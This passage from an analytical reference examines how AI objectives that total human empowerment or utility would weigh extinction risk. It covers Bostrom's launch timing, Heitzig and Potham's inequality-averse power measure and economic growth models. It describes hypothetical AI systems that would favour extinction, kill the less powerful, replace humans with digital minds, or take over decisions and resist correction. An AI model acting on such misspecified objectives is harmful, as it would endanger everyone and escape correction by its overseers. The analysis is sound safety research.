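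Parfit gives two reasons for taking the other side. Classical utilitarians care about the sum of happiness, most of which could lie ahead. Other people think that sum matters little but value science, art and progress towards a just world, and the greatest achievements in all of these may come in future centuries. Knutzen (2023), in *Unfinished Business*, calls the utilitarian version "Opportunity Cost" and notes that it holds only if happy lives continue to outnumber unhappy ones by enough. If most future lives were miserable, the same reasoning would favour extinction. Total empowerment, measured in bits, can't produce that result because nobody has less than zero bits. An AI that maximised it would favour humanity's survival even if nearly everyone wished they had never been born.

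Counting only particular people creates a further difficulty. Parfit points out that a large policy changes who meets whom and when they have children, so after three centuries two different policies would leave entirely different people alive. A policy that poisons the world in the year 2400 may therefore be worse for nobody, because its victims wouldn't have existed without it. Parfit thinks there must be an objection to such a policy but admits that he hasn't found the principle behind it. He would even prefer that the people who decide about nuclear energy not hear the argument, but an AI that counted only today's population would act on it.

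It would also give no weight to a hazard that began after the last of them had died. A time horizon that is too short causes the same omission, but this one would remain however far ahead the AI could plan.

### Counting only the living

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom works out in detail what follows if only existing people count. He considers whether and when to launch an AI far more capable than humans, and measures outcomes in years of life instead of bits.

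In his simplest model, the average person has 40 years left. If the launch succeeds, medicine improves so much that everyone's death rate stays at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year. That gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch kills everyone with probability x, it raises life expectancy as long as

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which means that x has to be below 97.1%. This is the break-even formula for the simple total, with 40 years in place of b and a gain of 1,360 years in place of g. Much smaller benefits still justify large risks. According to the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the cut-off is 33.3% if success adds only 20 years to people's lives, and 66.7% if it also makes life twice as good.

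Bostrom says that deciding whether to develop AI is more like a patient deciding whether to have risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition than like playing Russian roulette, the comparison critics of AI development often make. His reason is that about 170,000 people die every day and everyone now alive will die within decades.

The comparison works for a patient but not for humanity as a whole, because people die and others take their place. Whose bits the AI adds up therefore changes the answer more than any other assumption in this subject that I know of. If it adds up the bits of whoever is alive each year, and the population stays at 8 billion with 20 bits per person, longer lives add nothing to the total, so the AI would accept no extinction risk to bring them about. If it adds up only the future bits of people alive today, its break-even risk for the same medicine is 97.1%.

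Bostrom then considers delaying the launch while safety research reduces the risk, say by about 10% of what remains each year. Roughly one in 40 people now alive would die during a year's delay. When the risk is near 20%, about a fifth of them would have died in a failed launch anyway, so only about 2% of people would lose their chance of a much longer life because of the delay. Waiting another year is worthwhile as long as it lowers the risk by more than that. By his formula, it is best to launch when the risk has fallen to about 19%. The best delay is about eight months if the risk starts at 20%, and 9.4 years if it starts at 50%.

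Other assumptions make the model more cautious. Discounting later years by 3% lowers the cut-off in the simplest model from 97% to about 44%. Bostrom also considers people for whom each extra year of life is worth a little less than the one before. With that assumption, the 3% discount and a doubled quality of life, the risk at launch is still about 21% when safety research removes 10% of the risk a year and the starting risk is 50% or more. It is about 4% when research removes half of the risk each year. Giving priority to the worst off makes the model less cautious, because the old and the sick have less to lose by an early launch. (That priority raises the awkward question of whether the dead count among the worst off.)

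Counting future generations changes how harmful delay is. If the aim is to preserve the whole human future, ordinary deaths during the wait hardly matter, and what matters is the chance that something else ends humanity in the meantime. Suppose that chance is 0.1% a year and safety research removes 10% of the AI risk each year. The best time to launch is then when the AI risk has fallen to about 0.9%, not 19%. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs delay this way and finds that risks of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. It adds that people who care only about their own survival should accept higher risks.

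The obvious objection to Bostrom's model is that it gives no weight to extinction as such. In a footnote, he allows the probability of doom to stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies. A 10% chance of killing everyone then scores the same as the certain death of one person in ten, although the second outcome would leave 7 billion people alive. In the simplest version of the model, a launch that was certain to kill 96% of people would be worthwhile if the other 4% went on to live for 1,400 years each. If the launch instead left everyone healthy but unable to have children, the score wouldn't fall at all, even though humanity would eventually die out.

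Bostrom says that his analysis takes only one perspective and doesn't by itself support any policy. He also cites his own 2003 paper, which counted all future generations and found that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, still reads the new paper as a case for accelerating AI, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58, so under Bostrom's model he should want faster development than most people. Many people evidently want humanity to outlast them, and a total of their own remaining years or bits doesn't include that wish.

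### Adding more people

Including future people creates a different problem, because an AI could raise the total by causing more of them to exist. A population of 200 billion with 1 bit each would have 200 billion bits, compared with 160 billion today. It would score higher on the simple total, even though each person would have only one choice between two outcomes.

Parfit found the same pattern in totals of happiness and named it the Repugnant Conclusion. For any population of at least ten billion people with a very high quality of life, there is some much larger population that counts as better when happiness is totaled, even though its members have lives barely worth living. He compares this to a heap of bottles that each hold one drop of milk but together hold the greatest mass of milk. He answers the objection that nobody will ever face such a choice by saying that imaginary cases can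 still test a principle.

The parallel is loose because bits don't measure happiness, and someone with 1 bit might enjoy life more than someone with 20. But the objective is meant to give people control over their lives, and a crowded world where each person has almost none does that poorly.

Using a logarithm makes the problem worse, because a person's first bit takes far fewer extra outcomes than their twenty-first. Suppose an AI can create as many people as it likes and divides a fixed stock of outcomes equally among them. If n people have k outcomes each, the total is n × log2(k), and with n × k fixed it is highest when k is 3. Today's stock, at about a million outcomes for each of 8 billion people, would then support 2.8 million billion people with three outcomes each, and the total would be about 28,000 times what it is now. Real resources don't divide so neatly, but the objective still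 favours more people with fewer outcomes each. Adding up outcomes instead of bits would remove that pressure, but would favour one enormously powerful person over everyone else.

Doubling the number of people doubles the total, so the break-even extinction risk is 50%, compared with 4.8% for doubling everyone's options. The break-even risk would be 90% for a project that settled other planets and multiplied the population by ten, with 20 bits per person.

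Designers could use the average instead of the total, but an AI could then raise the score by killing everyone with fewer bits than average. Parfit makes this objection to averaging happiness among the living. He notes that the objection fails if the average covers the whole lives of everyone who ever lives, since early deaths then lower the average. But under that version, the loss of future generations doesn't matter unless they would have been better off than average, so the AI would again have something close to an equivalence view.

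Parfit also considers a limit on the value of extra people. Within any one period, they would stop adding value once the population was large enough, while a higher quality of life would always be an improvement. If an AI did not count people beyond the first 10 billion, the break-even risk for the tenfold population would drop from 90% to 20%. Each further century of survival would still count in full. Parfit rejects the simple form of this idea because he thinks the badness of suffering has no limit, so it would imply that a huge and mostly happy population with a few miserable members could be worse than no population at all. Bits are never negative, so a limit on the number of people who count avoids that result here.

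### Successors

A total also needs a definition of a person. If it covers only biological humans, a world in which posthumans or digital minds have replaced us scores zero, the same as a lifeless planet. The formula for empowerment applies to any agent that acts and senses, so it doesn't determine whether that score is right. The designers have to decide whose empowerment to include.

The case for counting successors rests on the reasons for caring about the future. If extinction is so bad because future happiness would be lost, digital minds that could be happy would make up for some of that loss. If science and art matter most, our successors might continue both. Knutzen's description of the Opportunity Cost view mentions the welfare of our species' descendants as well as our own. A human-only total would also lead to odd treatment of people who want to change. If someone gains the option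 of moving their mind into a computer, their score rises slightly because one more outcome is within their reach. If they take the option, their score drops to zero, as if they had died. The AI would therefore have a reason to offer the option and then to dissuade them from taking it.

The case against a broader definition is mostly about what an AI would do with it. Software is easy to copy, and a trillion digital minds with 20 bits each would have 125 times as many bits as humanity has now, so an AI that counted them in full would have a reason to replace us deliberately. If each counted for a thousandth of a human, just over 8 trillion of them would still outscore humanity. A high score also doesn't mean that anyone benefits, because a program can control many outcomes without having any experiences.

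A weight therefore does little to protect living people, but a condition on which successors count might. The AI could count a successor only if a person had freely chosen to become one, so it would gain nothing from making new minds. It would still have to judge whether the choice was free, and it might have influenced that choice.

Ord's plan for humanity suggests leaving the question until later. He wants people to reduce the risk of catastrophe to a low level first, and then take as long as they need to work out which futures are best, a period he calls the long reflection. Starting with a human-only total would fit that plan, as long as people could change the definition afterwards. If they couldn't, and later generations decided that their digital descendants were people too, the AI would still treat the replacement of humans by those descendants as extinction and would have a strong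 reason to prevent it.

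## What happens when the total protects the least powerful?

Under a simple total, taking power from people who have little of it counts as an improvement whenever others gain more bits than they lose. Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham have developed the most detailed alternative, an inequality-averse total in which gains to the powerful count for less than equal gains to the powerless. It also gives extinction far more weight. In the example of 8 billion people with 20 bits each, one natural setting of their formula allows an extinction risk of at most about one in a million, even if success would make everyone all-powerful. But this holds only if the total counts the dead as people without power. If it excludes them, extinction gets the best possible score.

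Heitzig and Potham introduced the measure in August 2025, in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, where they presented it mostly as a set of design choices. In an August 2026 paper, they derive most of it from axioms. Neither paper calculates a break-even risk for human extinction, so the break-even risks below are this reference's own calculations.

### From one goal to one score

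The measure starts with a person's chance of attaining one goal, which can be any condition of the world, such as a lamp being on. A goal that already holds scores 1. Any other goal scores the probability that the person will attain it, multiplied by a discount factor for each step they have to wait. With a factor of 0.99, a goal that someone is certain to attain in ten steps scores about 0.90. The AI needs a model of how people would behave if they had each goal, including the mistakes they would make, but it doesn't guess which goals they actually have.

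Individual power, I, combines these scores, C, over all of a person's possible goals:

I = log2 of the sum of C^ζ over goals

The exponent ζ (zeta) must be above 1 so that reliable options count for more, and Heitzig and Potham favour 2. In the corridor with four doors, the chosen door opens 70% of the time. If the four rooms are the person's only possible goals, each counts as 0.7² = 0.49 of an outcome. Together they count as 1.96 outcomes, or 0.97 bits, compared with 0.64 bits under channel capacity.

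The total for everyone at one moment, P, is

P = −log2 of the sum of 2^(−ξI) over people

where ξ (xi) sets the strength of the inequality aversion. When ξ is 1, 2^(−I) is just one divided by the number of outcomes within a person's reach. Call this the person's shortfall. Someone with 0 bits has a shortfall of 1, someone with 1 bit has a shortfall of 0.5, and someone with 20 bits has a shortfall of about a millionth. Raising P means reducing the sum of the shortfalls, and the logarithm in front only converts the result back into bits.

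Recall the plan that takes Ana from 10 bits to 14 and Ben from 10 to 7, which the simple total favours. P falls from 9 bits to 6.99, because Ben's shortfall grows far more than Ana's shrinks. Making Ana all-powerful wouldn't rescue the plan, since P could then reach only 7. (The sum still runs over separate individuals, so it misses power that people have only when they act together. In a footnote, Heitzig and Potham suggest scoring groups as well.)

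The last step combines different times and possible futures:

L = −log2 of the expected value of (S₀ + γS₁ + γ²S₂ + …)^ρ, where S = 2^(−ηP) in each period

Here γ is the AI's own discount factor. Raising η (eta) gives more weight to the worst periods, and raising ρ (rho) to the worst futures. If ξ, η and ρ are all 1, maximising L means minimising the expected discounted sum of everybody's shortfalls.

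The experimental evidence so far comes from one small grid world. Heitzig and Potham trained a simulated robot to raise the power of one simulated human behind a locked door. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of the way, even though it didn't know where the human wanted to go. Because there was only one human, the experiment doesn't test how the formula adds up different people's power, which is the part that matters most for extinction.

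### Why the curve flattens

One axiom requires that people whom a choice doesn't affect have no influence on the ranking. Together with some standard conditions, this means that the AI must add up some function of each person's bits. If all goals take everyone slightly longer to attain, all the scores C shrink by the same factor, so everyone loses the same number of bits. A second axiom requires that such a delay not reverse any ranking. Only three kinds of function meet this condition: a straight line, a curve that gets steeper as power grows, and the curve −2^(−ξI), which flattens out.

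The simple total uses the straight line. Two further axioms each rule out both the straight line and the steepening curve. The inequality axiom says that moving some power from a stronger person to a weaker one must count as an improvement. The axiom of limited trade-offs says that one person's loss can be so large that no gain to someone equally powerful makes up for it, whereas on a straight line a large enough gain always would.

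Heitzig and Potham also impose a "disempowerment focus", an axiom under which adding an all-powerful person to the population leaves P unchanged. They say their main worry is human disempowerment, so they don't want the most powerful people to carry much weight. This axiom alone would exclude the straight line and the steepening curve, since both grow without limit. For a fixed population, it adds nothing to the inequality axiom, which already produces the same curve. But it does affect how newcomers are scored, because if an all-powerful newcomer makes no difference, anyone less powerful makes the total worse.

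### How much risk the formula accepts

Assume for now that the dead stay in the sum with 0 bits, that people die only if humanity goes extinct, and that success or extinction takes effect at once and lasts. Every later period is then the same, so the AI's discount factor cancels out. With ξ, η and ρ all equal to 1, the sums of the shortfalls are:

- Decline the project: 8 billion × 2^(−20), or about 7,629.
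- Accept it, and everyone gains one bit: 8 billion × 2^(−21), or about 3,815.
- Accept it, and humanity goes extinct: 8 billion × 1.

Lower is better, so the AI accepts if

(1 − p) × 3,815 + p × 8 billion < 7,629

This gives a break-even risk of about 5 in 10 million, compared with 4.8% under the simple total. If success gave everyone unlimited power, the shortfalls would be zero, and the AI would accept any p below 7,629 / 8 billion, which is 2^(−20), or about one in a million. That is the highest limit any gain can produce. Making up for one death now takes a gain of one bit each for 2.1 million people, rather than 20 people.

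If η is 2, the AI squares the sums before comparing them. The ceiling becomes (7,629 / 8 billion)² = 2^(−40), or about one in a trillion. Doubling ξ or ρ instead has the same effect, because the ceiling is 2^(−ξηρb) when each person has b bits. The table shows how the break-even risk depends on the product of the three parameters.

| ξ × η × ρ | Break-even risk for one more bit each | Ceiling, with unlimited power for everyone |
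|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 4.8% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 2.2% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 0.03% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 5 in 10 million | 1 in a million |
| 2 | 7 in 10 trillion | 1 in a trillion |

The axioms of 2026 require only that each parameter be positive, so they are compatible with every row. As the product approaches zero, the formula turns back into the simple total. In the grid-world experiment ξ was 1 and η was 1.1, which would put the ceiling at about one in 4 million. (Economists use the same family of curves to describe aversion to risk.)

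An advantage of the low ceiling is that it limits the total extinction risk an AI would accept over many projects. Suppose an AI accepts one-bit projects one after another, each at exactly its break-even risk. Under the simple total, humanity's chance of surviving n projects is 20 / (20 + n), which is 50% after 20 projects and 10% after 180. Under the inequality-averse total with a product of 1, each extra bit halves the next acceptable risk, so the risks of an endless series of projects add up to no more than about one in a million.

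The same halving makes the AI more reluctant as people gain power. The ceiling is about one in a thousand for people with 10 bits and one in a billion for people with 30. The one-in-a-million figure therefore depends much more on the guess of 20 bits than the simple total's 4.8% does.

An AI with a low tolerance for extinction would also accept almost anything that prevents it. With the simple total, an AI would install a permanent totalitarian regime that leaves everyone with 15 bits instead of 20 only to avoid an extinction risk above 25%. With the inequality-averse total, a risk of 3 in 100,000 would be enough. This total gives little weight to lost freedom as long as people keep a moderate amount, because going from a million outcomes (20 bits) to 33,000 (15 bits) barely changes a person's shortfall.

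Under both totals, a living person with no choices, or 0 bits, counts the same as a dead person. If one person in a thousand is at 0 bits, a project that would raise all of them to 20 bits counts as much as saving a thousandth of humanity, which would justify an extinction risk of about 0.1% under either total. The totals differ in how much value they give to more options for people who already have plenty.

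### Catastrophes, past people and deliberate imprecision

With η and ρ at 1, the formula, like the simple total, is neutral between a shared one-in-a-million risk of death this year and 8 billion separate risks of the same size. With η at 2, the shared risk counts about 340,000 times as much as the separate ones, because the AI squares the sum for each period. This produces the conflict that Keeney found. If the two village doctors, Ann and Bob, are the only people in the sum, the AI would rather have Ann die for certain than split the risk fairly.

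A higher η also makes long-dead people relevant. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2001), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Population Ethics*, argue that a decision shouldn't depend on people it can't affect. In their example, a parent must choose between helping a disabled child and having a second child. Averaging everyone's well-being can make the answer depend on how good Euclid's life was. Euclid makes no difference when η is 1, because he adds the same shortfall to both sides of a comparison, but he does when η is 2. If the AI's sum included 100 billion people who have died, the break-even risk for one more bit would rise from 7 in 10 trillion back to about 5 in 10 million.

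The AI doesn't apply any of these limits strictly. Heitzig and Potham want it to maximise L only "softly", choosing better actions more often without always choosing the best, in case the measure misses something important about power. In their experiment, they set β, the parameter that controls how sharply the robot prefers better actions, to 5. With that setting and ξ, η and ρ at 1, an AI offered one bit for everyone at an extinction risk of one in a million, about twice the break-even risk, would accept around 10% of the time. At a risk of one in 100,000, it would accept about once in 160,000 decisions.

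Heitzig and Potham found a related problem in a thought experiment about boxes of switches. A robot opens the boxes one by one, hands over the switches whose labels a human can read, and keeps the rest. If some switches destroy the world, a softly maximising robot might flip one, so it does best to stop opening boxes once such switches become common enough. With a lower β, the robot should stop sooner, but it is also more likely to open another box by mistake. Heitzig and Potham suggest that the robot plan as though it will be error-prone later, then act more precisely than the plan assumes.

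### Keeping the dead in the total

Neither paper gives a rule for death, but a toy example from 2025 comes close. In it, a robot can give someone a pill that would put them in a permanent coma if they took it. A person in a coma still counts in the sum but can attain only one goal, staying alive, so they have 0 bits. Someone awake can attain 100 goals, and having the pill adds at most one more. With ξ × η = 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, Heitzig and Potham calculate that the robot should hand over the pill only if the chance that the person takes it is below about one in a million per step. That is about one in 10,000 over the hundred or so steps that matter at that discount factor. The simple total would accept a risk of about one in 500 for the same gain. The natural extension is to treat the dead like the comatose, which gives the break-even risks in the table.

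Even so, someone with no influence could score below zero. To justify setting ζ to 2, Heitzig and Potham consider a person who ends up in one of k outcomes by chance, whatever they do, and give that person −log2(k) bits. For this case they set aside their requirement that some goal hold in every state, which otherwise keeps scores from going below zero. If the world kept changing at random after extinction, with a million possible outcomes, each dead person would score about −20 bits by the same reasoning. The ceiling would then be one in a trillion, even with ξ, η and ρ at 1.

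The model must also keep running after everyone has died. Each further period of human life adds to the sum of shortfalls, so a history that stops scores better than one that continues. Heitzig and Potham work with finite models in which some states end the game. If extinction were one of these, its shortfall of 8 billion would be counted only once, while survival would add 7,629 at every step. With steps of one day and a discount rate of 3% a year, the ceiling would rise from one in a million to about 1.2%. An AI that gave weight to more than about a million steps would prefer immediate extinction to life as it is. Designers can avoid this by modelling extinction as a lasting state, but a programmer might well assume that the simulation can end once everyone has died.

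Ordinary deaths don't change the break-even risk for an extra bit, because both the bit and extinction affect only the people who are still alive. But they make longer lives very valuable, since each death raises a person's shortfall from a millionth to 1. With the figures from Bostrom's simplest model, a 3% discount rate, and a fixed list of people that includes nobody born later, the break-even risk for longer lives is about 44%, the same as in Bostrom's own model. The AI would therefore accept up to about a 44% risk of extinction for better medicine, though it would refuse a two-in-a-million risk for unlimited power that did nothing to lengthen lives.

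### Taking the dead out

An AI could instead sum only over the people alive at each moment. After extinction nobody is alive, so the sum is 0 and P is −log2(0), which is infinite. Everyone being dead then scores the same as everyone being all-powerful, so the AI would accept any extinction risk for any project, including one with no benefits.

Disasters short of extinction also score well. Killing half of humanity halves the sum and raises P by one bit, as much as giving everyone one more bit would. A world of 7,000 people with no choices at all would score better than a world of 8 billion people with 20 bits each, because its sum would be 7,000 rather than 7,629.

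Every ordinary birth lowers the score by adding to the sum. A newcomer with 20 bits adds about a millionth, but a baby who controls nothing adds 1, as much as a million adults with 20 bits. Keeping the dead in the total makes the formula count against killing people, but births still lower the score because the baby wasn't in the sum before. If everyone freely chose not to have children and the last generation died of old age, the total would be better than if humanity had continued, since each further generation would add people who live with some shortfall and then die.

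Heitzig and Potham fix the set of humans in advance and leave population ethics open, as they did in 2025. They say that such issues, and the question of who counts as human, are likely to arise in very large settings, much as in welfare theory. They don't propose either treatment of the dead. Their formula works as they intend while the set of people stays the same, but extinction changes that set.

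### Can a different starting point for new people fix it?

The disempowerment focus causes the trouble with births. Blackorby and colleagues define the critical level as the well-being at which adding a person makes a population neither better nor worse. If we define a critical level for power in the same way, the disempowerment focus sets it at infinity.

Philosophers have met the same difficulty in prioritarianism, the view that benefits to worse-off people matter more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* develops the view for fixed populations and discusses changing ones separately. Brown argues in *Prioritarianism for variable populations* (2007) that the simplest version isn't tenable once the population can vary, and proposes several revisions.

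One version scores a life at the neutral level as zero, so lives above that level add value. For power, the AI could score each living person at 1 − 2^(−I) and leave everyone else out. Someone with 0 bits would add nothing, someone with 20 bits would add almost 1, and extinction would score 0, the worst possible result. With η and ρ at 1, the break-even risks are the same as before, at 5 in 10 million for one more bit and one in a million at most. Births add value, and the calculation doesn't require a record of people who have died.

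The designers chose this version to protect the least powerful, but it would also reward creating huge numbers of people with little power. Two people with 1 bit each score 1 between them, slightly more than one person with 20 bits. A population of 16 billion with 1 bit each would therefore score higher than today's 8 billion people, if each of them has 20 bits. Under the simple total, it would take more than 160 billion people with 1 bit each to do so. *The Welfare Diffusion Objection to Prioritarianism* describes the same pattern for well-being, where a larger population can rank higher even though its total well-being is lower.

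A critical level above zero reduces that pressure. Suppose a person adds value only if they have more than c bits, so that each scores 2^(−c) − 2^(−I). For people with 20 bits, the ceiling on extinction risk becomes 2^(c−20), which is about one in a million when c is 0 and one in a thousand when c is 10. When c reaches 20, today's population adds nothing to the total, and the AI accepts any risk short of certain extinction for a gain. Above 20, it prefers extinction to the status quo. The choice of c, which determines whether a birth adds value, can therefore change the acceptable risk of extinction by a factor of a million.

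Blackorby and colleagues defend positive critical levels for well-being. They also prove that any rule that satisfies their basic axioms, ignores the well-being of unaffected people, and avoids negative critical levels must imply the repugnant conclusion or what they call the sadistic conclusion. The sadistic conclusion is that some population of good lives ranks below every population of bad ones. The equivalent for power, when c is 10, is that 1,024 people who each have 9 bits score worse than one person who has none.

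They recommend judging whole lives instead of single periods, because following a rule for populations can otherwise mean killing people whose lives are worth living. Over whole lives, killing someone shortens a life but doesn't change the number of people. Heitzig and Potham describe a variant that scores each person's lifetime power first and then combines the lifetimes, but that wouldn't be enough here. Each further year adds to a person's lifetime shortfall, so an early death improves the score unless the years after death count as 0 bits. Adding a new person also still lowers the total.

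### Does the right to a last choice justify the formula?

Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their inequality aversion may seem extreme. They defend it with the idea of minimal individual rights, citing Pattanaik and Suzumura's *Individual Rights and Social Evaluation* (1996). In the version the economist Amartya Sen made famous, each person should be able to settle at least one matter for themselves, whatever everyone else prefers. A choice between two options is one bit, so an AI that respects this idea should be very reluctant to take someone's last bit.

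They prove that if k is at most 2^ξ − 1, no gains to k people who start with 1 bit can make up for taking another person from 1 bit to 0. Before the change, these k + 1 people each contribute 2^(−ξ) to the sum, for a total of at most 1. Afterwards, the person with 0 bits contributes 1 alone and the others still contribute something, so the total exceeds 1.

With ξ at 1, the value chosen in 2025, k is 1. No gain to Ben alone can outweigh the loss of Ana's last choice, but gains to Ben and Cara together can. If each of them goes from 1 bit to slightly more than 2, the total improves even though Ana loses that choice. If the beneficiaries already have 20 bits each, one extra bit for each of just over a million people is enough to outweigh her loss. This protection is strong compared with the simple total, but it is a weak right because gains to enough people can override it.

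ξ would have to be about 33 to keep gains to everyone else alive, each starting with 1 bit, from outweighing the loss of Ana's last bit. In the 20-bit example, the highest extinction risk the AI would accept would then be less than one in 10^198. No project can be shown to be that safe, so the AI would do nothing.

The formula also gives a person's first bit of power no special status. Because of the delay axiom, only the gaps between people's power matter, so the same protection applies at every level. With ξ at 1, an AI may not take someone from 20 bits to 19 for any gain to one other person with 20. This has little to do with minimal rights, since the loser would still have half a million outcomes to choose from. The uniform protection is also why the formula accepts so little extinction risk, because a curve steep enough to protect the first bit is almost flat by the twentieth. The reasons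 for protecting people who have hardly any choices don't show that unlimited power for people with a million choices is worth only a one-in-a-million risk of extinction.

A designer could protect minimal rights separately instead of counting them in the total. Pattanaik and Suzumura treat rights as part of the decision procedure, by modelling what each person is entitled to do. *How to Take Rights Seriously* sets thresholds that every generation must be guaranteed, and chooses their levels partly by how much they would reduce welfare. An AI could guarantee everyone at least one bit of power and, above that floor, use a total that gives less priority to the least powerful. Heitzig and Potham mention using their own measure as a constraint. But extinction would put everyone below the floor, so a guarantee that allowed no chance of failure would make the AI refuse every project with any extinction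 risk. The designers would still have to decide what probability of a breach to allow.

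## What do economic models of growth against extinction show?

Economists have studied almost the same trade-off with money in place of power. They model how much risk of human extinction from AI a society should accept in return for faster growth in consumption (what people spend on goods and services). The answers range from more than one in three to almost zero. Most of the difference comes from choices about how quickly extra consumption loses value and how much being alive is worth by itself. An AI that totals empowerment also depends on both choices, but the second is easy to overlook because it is already included in the definition of a bit.

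### One curve for money and power

An extra $1,000 a year matters more to someone who lives on $5,000 than to someone who lives on $500,000. Economists usually describe this with a formula called constant relative risk aversion:

u(C) = (C^(1−θ) − 1) / (1 − θ)

Here C is consumption, u is the utility a person gets from it, and θ (theta) sets how quickly extra consumption loses value. When θ is exactly 1, the natural logarithm of C replaces the formula. Each doubling of consumption divides the value of the next dollar by 2^θ, so that value stays the same when θ is 0, halves when θ is 1, and falls to a quarter when θ is 2.

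Utility has a ceiling when θ is above 1. With θ at 2, the utility of consumption C is 1 − 1/C. Going from 1 unit of consumption to 2 adds 0.5, going from 2 to 4 adds 0.25, and going from 4 to 8 adds 0.125, so the gains from endless doubling add up to 1. With θ at 1, every doubling adds the same amount and there is no ceiling.

The same curve covers the rules for empowerment if C is replaced by X, the effective number of goals that a person can attain. The AI counts outcomes when θ is 0 and bits when θ is 1. When θ is 2, each person scores 1 − 1/X, where 1/X is their shortfall. This gives the inequality-averse total with ξ at 1, in the version that scores the dead as zero. (In general, θ is ξ + 1.) In the 20-bit example, the break-even risks for giving each person one more bit are 50%, 4.8% and 5 in 10 million under these three rules. Economists also use θ values of 0.7 and 1.5, which give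 break-even risks of 19% and 0.03%.

The match between empowerment and the utility of consumption doesn't extend to death, because a dead person has 0 bits of empowerment but the utility of consumption has no natural zero. The parameter θ determines how a rise from $40,000 to $80,000 compares with one from $80,000 to $160,000, but not how much better a life on $40,000 is than no life. Economists therefore often add a constant for being alive and set its size using evidence of what people pay to avoid a risk of death.

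Leaving the constant out can reverse the ranking of survival and extinction. A common shorter version of the formula, C^(1−θ) / (1 − θ), is negative at every level of consumption when θ is above 1. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) uses this version and sets extinction at zero, so extinction scores higher than life at any level of consumption. This is harmless there because the paper asks when households would want to veto AI development, and the assumption makes a veto harder to justify. But an AI that maximised the same score would aim for extinction, as it would under the inequality-averse total that leaves out the dead.

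### Jones's AI dilemma

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) sets out the model that later papers build on. A society chooses how many years to run an advanced AI. Each year raises everyone's consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. For simplicity, all the growth and risk arrive at once, and if people survive, they keep their new level of consumption forever. Population size and the discount rate then cancel out, as they do for a permanent gain under the simple total.

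Jones uses American data to value being alive. A typical estimate values the life of a 40-year-old with 40 years left at $10 million, or $250,000 a year, which is about six times average consumption of $40,000. Another year of AI is worthwhile as long as this multiple is below the ratio of growth (10%) to extinction risk (1%), which is 10. The multiple starts at about six and rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and less use for extra money.

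With θ at 1, the multiple reaches 10 only after 40 years of AI use, when consumption has grown 55-fold and the total extinction risk is 33%. With θ at 2, it reaches 10 after 4.5 years, when consumption is up by 57% and the total risk is 4%. With θ at 3, it takes 2.4 years and the total risk is 2%.

If the AI is twice as dangerous, at 2% a year, the ratio is 5, which is below 6, so the society should not use the AI at all, even with θ at 1. Doubling the yearly danger therefore changes the best choice from accepting a one-in-three risk of extinction to accepting no risk. Jones calls both values for the danger "completely made up".

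In his second model, humanity faces a single risk of extinction when the AI is launched. If humanity survives, consumption grows by 10% a year instead of 2%. The highest acceptable risk is 35% with θ just above 1, 4.9% with θ at 2 and 1.9% with θ at 3. Jones then assumes that the AI makes consumption infinite on the first day. The highest acceptable risks for the same values of θ rise to 93%, 7.1% and 2.6%.

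The rise at θ = 2 is small because utility has a ceiling. If a year of life is worth six times consumption, utility today is 6 and the ceiling is 7, so infinite wealth adds only a sixth. That would justify a risk of one in seven, or 14%, if consumption would otherwise stay the same. But ordinary growth of 2% a year would take people part of the way to the ceiling, which halves the acceptable risk. When θ is 1 or below, there is no ceiling, and the society should accept any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing and prefers values above 1. The simple total has θ at 1, so an AI that maximises it and could offer people unlimited bits should also accept any risk short of certain extinction.

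### When AI also lengthens lives

The highest acceptable risk is much higher if AI also halves the death rate, from 1% a year to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. With 10% growth, it rises from 4.9% to 29% at θ = 2 and from 1.9% to 26.5% at θ = 3. Extra years of life don't lose value the way extra money does, and the loss from extinction is also measured in years of life. Jones (2025) says in a set of slides that each person dies from cancer or from AI, and only the total risk matters.

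Giving more weight to the future increases the contrast. Jones lowers the discount rate so that, with longer lives, the future counts almost in full. At θ = 2, the limit for infinite consumption alone falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, because the future that extinction would destroy now counts for more. If lives also become longer, the limit rises from 30% to 91%.

This result depends on faster population growth rather than on longer life itself. Jones holds the birth rate fixed, so when fewer people die, the population grows half a percentage point faster forever. If births fell enough to cancel that out, his formula would give 4.9% and 1.9% again. Jones denies that the fixed birth rate matters. To support this, he gives a second example in which the same number of people are born each year but live twice as long, which would justify a 50% extinction risk. But the population doubles in that example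 too, so the gain still comes from having more people alive at any one time.

Like Bostrom, Jones treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of people. He notes that many reject this equivalence and that their view would lead to lower limits.

A society that can't or won't stop AI can still pay to make it safer. Jones's later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), starts from the same kind of estimate of what a life is worth. On that estimate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, which is more than a year of GDP per person. If the danger is spread over two decades, that could justify spending 5% of GDP a year, depending on how well the spending works. In most of the cases he models, spending at least 1% a year is worthwhile even if future generations are given no weight. According to Andrew Leigh's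 lecture *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026), the figure in Jones's baseline is above 8%.

### Growiec and Prettner's scenarios

Jones's danger comes all at once. Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner add dangers that appear later in *The Economics of p(doom)*, which they revised in April 2026. They break the path to extinction into four steps. AI that outperforms humans at every economically valuable task arrives with probability p₁. It takes over the main decisions with probability p₂. Its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start with probability p₃. If they don't, the AI may still resist correction when its goals later turn out to be wrong, with probability p₄. The probability of doom is

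p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

If each step has a probability of 50%, the result is about 19%. Growiec and Prettner stress that such inputs are only illustrations.

The later failures don't require malice. An AI might maximise a measure of consumption that leaves out fresh water or breathable air. This would do no harm until the AI found a way to supply everything else without clean water or air. Or the AI might run so much of the economy that people couldn't survive if it stopped working.

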